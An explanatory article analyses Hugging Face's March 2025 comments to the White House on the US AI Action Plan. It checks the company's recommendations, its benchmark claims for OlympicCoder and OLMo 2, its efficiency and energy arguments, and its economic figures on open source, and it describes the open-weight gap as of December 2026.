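# Hugging Face's 2025 comments to the White House on the US AI Action Plan

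## The White House request and Hugging Face's answer

In March 2025, Hugging Face sent the White House a written proposal in response to its request for public ideas on a national artificial intelligence (AI) Action Plan. The company runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models. It advised the government to support open models, which anyone can download, run and alter, along with open research and smaller models that need less computing power. The company believed this would give the country more capable AI for the money, spread the technology through the economy and make it more secure.

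### From executive order to 10,068 comments

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. He also told them to review all federal agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that obstructed the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. The order does not address open models.

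On 6 February, the National Science Foundation published a *Request for Information* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Such a request is a public call for written comments, which the agency may use or ignore. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March. The notice listed some twenty possible topics, from chips to export controls, including "open source development", and encouraged respondents to propose concrete actions. According to the notice, the administration wanted to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on private companies. In a press release, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the White House extended the invitation to the American public.

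NITRD, the federal office that collected the answers, later posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. OSTP director Michael Kratsios said in a White House statement that the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

Any one comment may have carried little weight. A US agency proposing a binding rule must by law consider the comments it receives, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. An action plan is not a binding rule, and OSTP promised only to take the comments "into consideration". Even on binding rules, comments have a modest effect. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Raw counts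 can also mislead. For their own study, they gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, and kept 2,664 as substantive. Most of the discarded comments were under two pages long, and most of those short comments came from individuals. The 10,068 responses on the Action Plan probably include many short notes too, so a detailed paper from a company competed with fewer substantive responses than the total suggests.

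Respondents to the request had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, which makes a comment's influence harder to trace. The plan, released on 23 July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, but a resemblance between the plan and a given comment does not by itself show where an idea came from.

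### Hugging Face and its stake in open models

Hugging Face, founded in 2016, runs a platform where people share AI models and the datasets that go with them, much as programmers share code on GitHub. The company also writes free software, including the Transformers and Diffusers libraries, which are standard tools for running and sharing models. In the submission, Hugging Face (2025) reported 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models. In September 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA counted more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

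Most of Hugging Face's platform is free. Companies pay for private versions of it and for having Hugging Face run models for them on cloud computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue was $53 million at the end of 2024, before the submission, and $81 million at the end of 2025, after it. Hugging Face had a very large user base, but these estimates suggest it was a small business when it submitted its comments.

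Hugging Face's business does better when more organisations choose open models. A hospital that adapts an open model needs somewhere to find it, store it, alter it and perhaps run it. Hugging Face charges organisations that want to store, alter or run models privately or at scale. A hospital that rents a closed model from its developer has much less use for the platform. Public spending on open models, shared datasets and computing for small developers would therefore enlarge Hugging Face's market as well as serve the purposes the company gives for it. The submission describes the company's tools and experience at length but doesn't mention its paid services. The company's arguments may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence behind them.

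By 2023 Hugging Face's investors, which had interests of their own, included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and Salesforce, according to FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026), which attributes the platform's value to its neutrality among them. That neutrality is now in question because Nvidia, only one of several shareholders when Hugging Face wrote to the White House in 2025, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, according to Estrada's *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and to rival chips. The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*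 (2026). The purchase was still awaiting regulatory clearance on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The submission focuses on what a developer releases. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further to change its behaviour.

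The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's service. The closed model Hugging Face uses most for comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. One example is Hugging Face's OlympicCoder, a small model for programming problems, for which the company also published its recipe for the final stage of training. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, training data, code and method. Hugging Face calls such models "maximally open" and gives OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2, as an example.

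An organisation that has only a model's weights can run the model on an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, and keep the same version indefinitely. To inspect what the model learned from, it also needs the training data. Hugging Face says that access to data and training procedures allows the kind of investigation that security certification in a critical setting would require.

The submission's terms are less precise than this scale. Hugging Face uses "open", "open source" and "open technical systems" side by side, sometimes for models and sometimes for ordinary software. Others were also imprecise, and the Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025) records a request that the government adopt a single definition of open source AI to end the confusion.

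### What the submission asks for

Three Hugging Face employees, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman, signed the submission. The company sent it on 14 March 2025, a day before the deadline, and summarised it five days later in a blog post, *AI Policy @🤗* (2025). The submission makes sixteen recommendations in three parts, each of which begins with an argument.

The first part concerns open source and open science. Hugging Face points out that commercial developers themselves build on shared work, such as the programming library PyTorch and the published research behind the transformer, the design that most current language models use. Businesses adopt open models, in its account, because they cost less to build on, can be adapted to a particular job and reduce dependence on one supplier. It also warns that publishers now sell their archives to closed developers for hundreds of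 millions of dollars, which could price small developers out of good training data. The six requests are:

1. Put the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) fully into operation and expand it. This federal programme, then a pilot in which Hugging Face took part, gives researchers computing power, data and tools.
2. Reserve part of the computing capacity that taxpayers fund for open-source AI projects.
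3. Widen access to training data, with tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public collections and simpler legal compliance for those that share data responsibly. Two sub-points cover investment in high-quality open datasets and clear rules on anonymity, consent and the tracking of use.
4. Support programmes through which organisations in fields such as health care, manufacturing and education develop AI systems for their own needs.
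5. Expand the role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, in bringing AI experts together.
6. Improve the data that researchers use to test how well and how reliably models perform.

The second part is about getting AI into use at a bearable cost. Small firms struggle to pay for AI, electricity is growing scarce, and running a model for many users can in the end consume more energy than training it did. Reliability comes in here too. A developer can change a closed model underneath its customers, whereas a model on an organisation's own machines stays as it is. Hugging Face asks the government to:

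7. Fund research into models that keep their performance with less computation and energy, including ways to transfer the abilities of a large model to a much smaller one and models that run on small local devices.
8. Develop federal standards for measuring and reporting the efficiency of AI systems, along the lines of the Energy Star label.
9. Promote the principle of choosing the most efficient tool that meets the need.
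10. Help agencies share their AI expertise with one another.
11. Train agencies and other organisations to evaluate the AI systems they buy or deploy.
12. Invest in evaluations that represent the real range of uses and users. Hugging Face prefers open ones, because outsiders can neither compare nor properly scrutinise the tests that developers run in private.

Security and standards make up the third part. Its premise is that AI systems, for all their novelty, are digital information systems first, so that decades of experience with software security apply to them. Software makers already supply lists of the components in a program, and Hugging Face suggests that written descriptions of a model and its training could do the same job for AI. Here there are four requests:

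13. Ensure that those who use AI where security is at stake know enough about how a system was developed to identify its risks.
14. Build up the government's ability to develop AI systems for specific purposes, where a general commercial product might put information at risk.
15. Set up partnerships in which agencies and companies evaluate AI together, with an explicit mandate to favour open test data and tools.
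16. Extend existing cybersecurity practice to AI, drawing above all on experience with open-source software.

Hugging Face's proposals mainly call for public investment and technical capacity. The administration had asked about burdensome requirements, but only the request on data would reduce a legal burden. Hugging Face did not ask for a guarantee that developers may release model weights freely, and it gave no dollar figures for its proposals. Several of them, such as sharing expertise between agencies, would be just as useful to a government that bought only closed models.

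### How the press read it

Trade publications treated the submission mainly as a statement about open source. VentureBeat presented it as a dissent from an industry that was mostly asking for light regulation, and as part of a contest between small technology companies like Hugging Face and big ones like OpenAI and Google. This is partly right, since Hugging Face did ask for public resources that would help small developers. But Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman also name Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta as contributors to their platform, and close by calling open and proprietary innovation complementary, which VentureBeat mentions only in its last paragraph.

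Most of the quotations that VentureBeat attributes to the submission come from the blog post, which is more combative. One is the claim that a robust AI strategy "must leverage open and collaborative development". The corresponding passage in the submission gives open approaches "a critical role to play", which leaves more room for closed models.

The AI News (2025) article of 20 March stayed closer to the original, following it almost sentence by sentence and repeating the company's economic estimates without examining them. It summarises all three parts of the document but lists recommendations only from the first, omitting the ten specific requests on efficiency, evaluation and security. It also replaces the request for tax incentives with a general call to "support organisations" that contribute to public data.

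## The claim that small open models can match large closed ones

Hugging Face cites two models as evidence that open research can keep up with commercial developers. It says OlympicCoder beats Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OLMo 2 matches OpenAI's o1-mini. It adds that models with 2 billion weights can now do what took more than 100 billion two years earlier. The OlympicCoder result is real but covers only one programming contest. The OLMo 2 claim goes well beyond what the model's developer reported.

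### OlympicCoder against Claude 3.7

OlympicCoder came out of Open R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a progress report published three days before the submission, the team collected more than 10,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and had R1 write nearly 100,000 solutions to them, reasoning included. It then further trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on the solutions written in C++. Training the smaller model took a single server with eight Nvidia chips.

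The team tested the resulting models on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks. Every model wrote 50 solutions for each subtask. The contest allows only 50 submissions per problem, so the team's software picked 50 of each model's solutions to a problem, taking the subtasks in turn and preferring longer answers. A solution earned a subtask's points only if it passed every check within the time limit.

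Hugging Face published the scores as a chart. Mounish V (2025), in *Does Hugging Face's 7B Model Beat Claude 3.7?*, read it as showing 129 points out of a possible 600 for the 7-billion-weight OlympicCoder and 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nvidia's researchers later ran the same benchmark and reported 127 for the small OlympicCoder in *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which supports the first number. They did not test Claude, so the 93 depends on Mounish V's reading of the chart, although the Open R1 team states in its text that OlympicCoder surpassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

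Both scores are low. A bronze medal took 217 points and a gold 360, according to *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), so OlympicCoder earned about three-fifths of the points needed for bronze. None of the more than 40 models Hugging Face tested scored high enough for a medal, though OpenAI's o1 came close. The comparison with Claude 3.7 also favored Hugging Face's claim. In February, a month before Hugging Face submitted its comments, OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that its o3 model had passed the gold threshold on the same six problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI did not release o3 until April, but the best closed models were already far ahead of OlympicCoder in this contest.

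The scores also depend on how the test is set up. Alibaba's QwQ-32B got 144 points in Hugging Face's test, by Mounish V's reading, and 175.5 in Nvidia's. That difference is nearly as large as OlympicCoder's lead over Claude. QwQ-32B also finished behind the larger OlympicCoder in Hugging Face's test but ahead of it in Nvidia's.

Claude did better than OlympicCoder on LiveCodeBench, a broader test that collects new problems from several contest sites. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a ByteDance paper, reports that with one attempt per problem, the small OlympicCoder solved 37.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, solved 53.3%. The test put OlympicCoder at a slight disadvantage, because LiveCodeBench requires Python and the model had trained on C++. Contest problems are also very different from most programming work. The Qwen model from which Hugging Face built the small OlympicCoder resolved only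 4.2% of a set of real software issues when it followed a fixed procedure, and 1% when it had to plan its own work.

Hugging Face says in one passage of the submission that OlympicCoder beat Claude on "complex math questions" and in another that it beat Claude at coding, which is correct. The example also fits poorly in an argument about American leadership, because Hugging Face made OlympicCoder by training one Chinese model on the answers of another. Hugging Face contributed the problem collection, the training recipe and the test, and published all of them. The case does support the more modest point that a small team can build a strong specialist model from open weights, whatever their country of origin.

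### OLMo 2 and the wrong "mini"

Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B on 13 March 2025, the day before Hugging Face sent its submission. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes the model as the first fully open one to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. Ai2 does not mention o1-mini, the model that Hugging Face names.

GPT-4o mini is a small, cheap chat model that answers directly. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, which makes it much stronger at mathematics and programming. Ai2 described reasoning models as an area where it hoped to do more. A White House official reading the submission would have concluded that a fully open American model had matched a specialized reasoning model, when it had outperformed a cheaper, simpler kind of model. Hugging Face may just have confused the two names.

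Even the comparison with GPT-4o mini needs some caution, since Ai2 notes that formatting problems caused large drops in that model's scores on some tests. One of OLMo's developers estimated in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI* that fully open models were about 18 months behind closed ones. OLMo 2 is still a better example of American open research than OlympicCoder. Ai2 published everything needed to rebuild it and says training it cost a third as much as training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, which performs about as well.

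### How developers make models smaller

Hugging Face named three techniques that reduce the computation a model needs "while maintaining performance". All three usually cost some performance.

**Distillation** trains a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. The developer gathers problems, has the teacher solve them and discards malformed answers. The student then predicts each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. OlympicCoder learned from R1 this way.

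Interconnects explains that Google uses a stricter form of distillation for its Gemma models, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "for" a probability of 70% and "while" 20%, the student learns from both numbers, not just from the word the teacher chose. Training minimises the sum of −p log q over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, while the looser form needs only its answers, so a rival can try the looser form on a closed model. That practice has since become the subject of a policy dispute.

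Ahmad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 736,712 solutions generated by R1, then compared them with R1 on LiveCodeBench to measure how much performance a student model loses relative to its teacher. The figures are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 98.5 | 79.8 | 37.4 | 65.6 |
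| Student, 32 billion weights | 98.4 | 77.2 | 30.4 | 61.7 |
| Student, 14 billion weights | 97.6 | 74.4 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| Student, 7 billion weights | 95.4 | 64.0 | 18.0 | 51.3 |

The smallest student model kept nearly all of the teacher model's ability on easy problems but less than half of it on hard ones. A student trained only on failed solutions scored 52.3%, while one trained on the same number of correct solutions scored 47%. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference to the failed solutions coming from harder problems.

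**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, 7 billion weights take 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits they take 3.5 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. A program divides the weights into small blocks and finds the range of values in each block. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program spreads 16 levels across the range and rounds each weight to the nearest one. It also records the spacing so the computer can later turn the stored codes back into approximate weights. In a block that runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

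These errors are small, but they add up over billions of multiplications, and very coarse rounding can spoil a model's answers. Actual files are somewhat larger than calculated. Mounish V gives about 15 GB for the small OlympicCoder and 4.68 GB for a compressed version. The difference arises because the model has slightly more than 7 billion weights and a compressed file must also store the spacing for each block.

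**Pruning** removes the parts of a model that contribute least. The developer runs the model on sample text, estimates how much each weight or layer affects the output, deletes the least important ones and trains the rest a little further to recover lost performance. Deleting half of 7 billion weights would leave 7 GB at 16 bits per weight. Deleting scattered weights saves little time unless the chip can skip them, so developers often remove whole layers or other large units, which tends to hurt performance more. The loss may not show in a test that resembles the sample text, and can appear later with rare facts or less common languages.

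Hugging Face cites its own SmolLM models as proof that models can be made smaller and still perform well. But it trained those models small from the start, so they mainly show how well a small model can perform with careful training.

### From 100 billion weights to 2 billion

Hugging Face claims that 2-billion-weight models now match 100-billion-weight models, but it names no task, test or pair of models. If this were true in general, it would matter a great deal, because at 16 bits, 100 billion weights take up 200 GB and need several data-centre chips, while 2 billion take up 4 GB and can run on a good phone.

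There is a trend in this direction. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracks the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. In 2022 that was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, and by 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. But passing one threshold on one multiple-choice test does not show that a small model can do everything the larger one does, and 3.8 billion is nearly twice Hugging Face's figure. Fully open models needed even more weights. Ai2 needed 13 billion to surpass the last version of GPT-3.5, according to its developer's article in Interconnects. The article describes small models as excellent at narrow tasks such as mathematics and some coding, but short on depth and knowledge of the world.

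### Energy

Hugging Face supports its case for efficiency with an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity by 2026, as much as Japan. That figure is near the top of the forecast in the agency's *Electricity 2024* report, which ranged from 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a central estimate of about 800, and included cryptocurrency. In April 2025, a month after the submission, the agency published *Energy and AI*, which estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The later figures exclude cryptocurrency, which explains part of the difference. Even so, Hugging Face presented a high scenario as the expected outcome, and the agency now expects demand on that scale around 2030 rather than 2026.

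Fast-growing demand is a good reason to care about efficiency, but a smaller model does not always use less energy for a given job. It needs less computation per word, yet it may generate more words or need more attempts. In Hugging Face's olympiad test, each model generated about 2,050 solutions across 41 subtasks, or about 50 per subtask.

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking of models on three years of olympiad problems, includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model. It used 17.4 million tokens per test at a cost of $3.55 and scored 39%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used fewer than a million tokens, cost $1.26 and scored 97%. Prices reflect more than energy, but the stronger model was clearly cheaper on these hard problems. A small model is much more likely to bring a real saving on easy problems, where a student nearly equals its teacher. Hugging Face's request for federal standards to measure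 efficiency therefore makes sense, provided that the standards count energy per completed task rather than per word.

### Reliability

To argue that tailored AI systems would make fewer mistakes, Hugging Face says that studies have found error rates "as high as 19%" in some health care applications of AI. The phrase "as high as" suggests that this is a worst case. Hugging Face does not say which applications these were or what counted as an error, and it does not compare the rate with that of doctors or specialised models. Without those details, the figure cannot show that tailored systems would be more reliable.

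The argument about stable versions is better, since a developer's replacement for a closed model may be worse for some purposes. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.0 and the June 2023 version at 121.8, although the margins of error overlap. Closed developers offer some protection, because customers can keep requesting a dated version, such as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 on Epoch AI's list, until the developer withdraws it. An organisation that holds the weights doesn't face that deadline, which is valuable for, say, a hospital that has spent months validating a system.

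Hugging Face calls locally hosted models more reliable "by design". They are easier to keep constant, but their accuracy depends on the model and the task. A model that never changes also keeps its faults, and the organisation hosting it has to find and install any improvements itself. Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. When the Open R1 team asked OlympicCoder what 1 + 1 is, the model skipped its usual reasoning and added an unrequested Python program to its answer. When the team inserted the marker that opens a passage of reasoning, the same model reasoned at length.

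### The gap in December 2026

Open-weight models have since far surpassed OlympicCoder's result. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an American model that OpenAI had released for download that August, reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. This was the first gold for an open-weight model. The method required a great deal of computation because the model generates many candidate solutions. When the same model produced a single solution each time, it earned 40.7% of the points, according to Nvidia's *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026).

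By then the closed models had improved too. At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores in the Vals AI ranking. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, came eleventh with 82%.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models across a wider range of tests, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. It measures how far behind an open-weight model is by the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable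 5.2, scored 368. The true gap may be larger, since developers may have reached these scores earlier with models that they keep private.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on new tasks.

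The same analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Hugging Face wrote its comments two months later, when the case for parity looked unusually strong. Raschka's data do not show the same low point. He puts R1 130 days behind at its release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from 2024, only 71 days behind.

An open-weight model can briefly come close to the lead. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on another of its indexes, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. When Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, the model was already 64 days behind by Raschka's measure, and it has since fallen another month behind. Interconnects describes this as perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making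 new and more valuable tasks possible.

China's lead in open weights partly reflects its companies' circumstances. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone.

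The open models that now come closest to the closed leaders are much larger than those Hugging Face promoted in 2025. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, over 150 times as many as the small OlympicCoder. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 2,200 GB, so few small firms could run the model on their own machines. Full openness is also rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included details of its training data.

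## The economic case for openness and what the government adopted

Hugging Face also argued that public money spent on open technology pays for itself many times over. Three of its four main figures come from research on ordinary open-source software, and the fourth comes from a company survey that IBM commissioned. These figures are good evidence that shared software is valuable, but not a basis for predicting the return on new public spending on open AI models. The AI Action Plan adopted much of what Hugging Face asked for, but none of its requests on efficiency.

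### The 2,000-fold multiplier

Hugging Face told the White House that open systems have "an estimated 2000x multiplier effect", so that a $4 billion investment could generate $8 trillion in value. The numbers come from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. Using data on the open-source code in companies' products and websites, *The Value of Open Source Software* estimates that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. The estimate rises to $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own version of each package it uses.

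For the second figure, the researchers multiplied the cost of writing each package by the number of companies using it, as Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. If package i costs cᵢ to write and nᵢ companies use it, the ratio of the second figure to the first is Σcᵢnᵢ / Σcᵢ, or about 2,100. This is roughly the average number of companies that use a package, with expensive packages counting for more.

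Suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. If each company had to write its own, they would spend $2 billion in total, 2,000 times the original cost. Now suppose the government spends $1 million on a new package, and 50 companies adopt it instead of each buying a commercial product for $30,000. They save $1.5 million in total, which is a decent return but only 1.5 times the investment. If nobody adopts the package, the return is zero. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou looked only at widely used packages, so their $4.15 billion figure leaves out the cost of projects that failed to attract users.

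Whitacre's main objection is that, without open-source software, companies would mostly buy software instead of writing it. An appendix to the working paper explores this possibility by having a single firm recreate each package and sell it. Whitacre reads the result as $177 million, about 50,000 times smaller than the headline figure. That is also much less than the cost of writing the software once, so it probably understates what users gain. Even the main method gives a wide range, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*.

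About 3,000 developers, 5% of the total, account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion in the working paper, according to The Decoder's *Study: Open source and nearly 3,000 developers*. This suggests a government could do a lot of good by supporting the few people who maintain code that thousands of companies already use.

### The loss of 2.2% of GDP

Hugging Face wrote that the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without any open-source contributions. This is an accurate quotation from Blind and Schubert's *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (2023), a study by two economists at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. They followed 32 countries from 2000 to 2018 and counted each country's commits, the changes that programmers save to shared code, on GitHub. Then they estimated how GDP (Y) varies with capital (K), employment (L), the country's own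 commits (C) and the rest of the world's commits (W):

log Y = α log K + β log L + γ log C + δ log W + other factors

The other factors include research spending, patents and payments for the use of intellectual property. Blind and Schubert found that δ is 0.049, so 1% more commits in the rest of the world goes with about 0.049% more GDP at home. But γ is −0.027, so more commits from the country itself go with lower GDP. Their explanation is that the country pays for the work while everyone else, including its competitors, gets the result for free.

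To model a world without open source, Blind and Schubert reduced both kinds of commits by 100%. The average country loses 4.9% of GDP from having nothing to use but avoids a 2.7% loss by no longer contributing, for a net loss of 2.2%. This extrapolates far beyond the small percentage changes that the estimates describe. Applied directly, the equation gives a GDP loss of about 1.5% if all commits are halved and about 10% if 99% of them are removed. With no commits at all, it gives no result.

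The hypothetical loss is also worldwide. Blind and Schubert compared a world with open-source software to one without it, whereas Hugging Face argued that the United States must lead. A country that contributes nothing can still use what others write, and in this model a small country does better that way. China and Europe gain from American code, and the United States gains from theirs. The American share of commits fell from 65% in 2001 to 41% in 2018, while China's rose from almost nothing to 8%.

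Other results in the study support Hugging Face's case for American investment in open source better than the 2.2% does. The loss from a country's own contributions shrinks as its workforce grows and becomes a gain for large countries, probably because more of the benefit stays in the country. The coefficients put the turning point at roughly 20 million workers in one version of the model and 50 million in another, and the United States has far more than either. Countries that spend heavily on research also lose less. These results are less certain than the 2.2%, however. For instance, the estimated effect of country size on the benefit from other countries' code is positive in one version of the model and negative in the other.

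### Europe's €65 billion to €95 billion

Blind and Schubert also worked on the source of Hugging Face's third figure, Blind, Böhm and colleagues' *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (2021), which the European Commission commissioned. The researchers estimated that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, with an economic impact of between €65 billion and €95 billion. To estimate the investment, they counted at least 260,000 contributors in the EU and more than 30 million commits. As Wladawsky-Berger explains in *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy* (2022), they judged this to be the work of about 16,000 full-time employees and multiplied that number by average personnel costs.

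What the €65 billion to €95 billion measures is less clear. Wladawsky-Berger equates it with 0.4% to 0.6% of EU GDP, the same gain Blind and colleagues expected from a 10% increase in contributions. The range therefore seems to describe the effect of both all existing open-source software and a 10% increase in it. Blind and Schubert's later estimates for EU countries are much lower, implying that 10% more commits everywhere would raise GDP by about 0.08%, or €13 billion.

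Dividing €65 billion by €1 billion gives a ratio of 65 to 1, which overstates the return because the economy in 2018 also drew on code from many earlier years and other countries. Blind and colleagues estimate that cumulative benefits were slightly more than 10 times costs, or slightly more than 4 times once hardware and other capital costs are included. Hugging Face quoted the GDP range but left out these ratios. A return of 4 to 1 would still be a strong argument for public investment, but it is a five-hundredth of the multiplier that Hugging Face presented.

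### The survey of returns on AI

The fourth figure concerns AI directly. Hugging Face said that open-source AI tools "bring financial returns", and its evidence was that 51% of companies that use them report a positive return on investment, against 41% of those that don't. These percentages come from a survey that the polling firm Morning Consult carried out for IBM (2024), which sells open-source software and services and had invested in Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not tell the White House who had paid for the survey. IBM was more careful, saying only that using open-source tools "may correlate to greater financial viability".

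Morning Consult questioned 2,413 technology managers online in 12 countries, only 220 of them in the United States, and did not weight the answers. The managers rated their own companies' returns. Their reports, set out in Morning Consult's *ROI of AI* (2024), give several reasons to doubt that open source caused the difference:

- The two groups overlap in what they use. Of all the managers, 67% said their companies bought or leased AI tools, 61% took them from open-source projects and 55% developed them in-house. Many "open-source" companies must also have been paying customers of closed developers.
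- Larger companies were more likely to base most of their AI on open source, and they had also made more progress with AI in general.
- In India, 89% of managers reported using open-source tools and 87% reported significant progress with their AI strategy. Differences between countries could therefore produce part of the gap.

Every company in the survey had more than 100 employees, so the survey provides little evidence about the small firms Hugging Face was most concerned about. For those firms, Hugging Face cited a forecast that global AI spending will reach $632 billion in 2028, but total spending doesn't show whether a small firm can afford the technology.

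### From software to AI models

The software studies apply directly to the part of AI that is ordinary open-source software, such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's own libraries, which companies would have to replace if they disappeared. Model weights resemble software in that they cost almost nothing to copy, so one expensive training run can serve thousands of users.

Open models differ from open-source software in other ways that weaken the comparison. A software library costs little to run, but a company using an open model has to pay for computation every time, so the part it gets for free is a smaller share of the total cost. Thousands of volunteers can improve a library piece by piece, whereas a single company usually trains a large model and outsiders can't easily merge their improvements into it. A leading open-weight model may also be out of date within months, while useful software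 can last for decades.

If open models disappeared, most companies would rent a closed model. Hardly any would train their own from nothing, although the $8.8 trillion estimate assumes that companies would build their own replacements. The benefit of an open model is therefore the difference in price, plus the value of control and privacy to the user, minus any loss in quality. None of Hugging Face's figures measures that difference. The data behind the software studies also end in 2018 and 2020, before companies widely used large language models.

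### What Hugging Face wanted the public to pay for

The best economic reason for public investment is that private companies will produce fewer free models and datasets than would be worthwhile, because creators can't collect most of the benefit. This argument doesn't depend on the multiplier. Hugging Face asked the government to fill the gap with computing power and data.

Hugging Face's two requests on computing would serve different groups. The national programme NAIRR supports researchers, whether or not they publish their models. Reserving a share of publicly funded computers would have directed public money to work with open results, including work by small companies.

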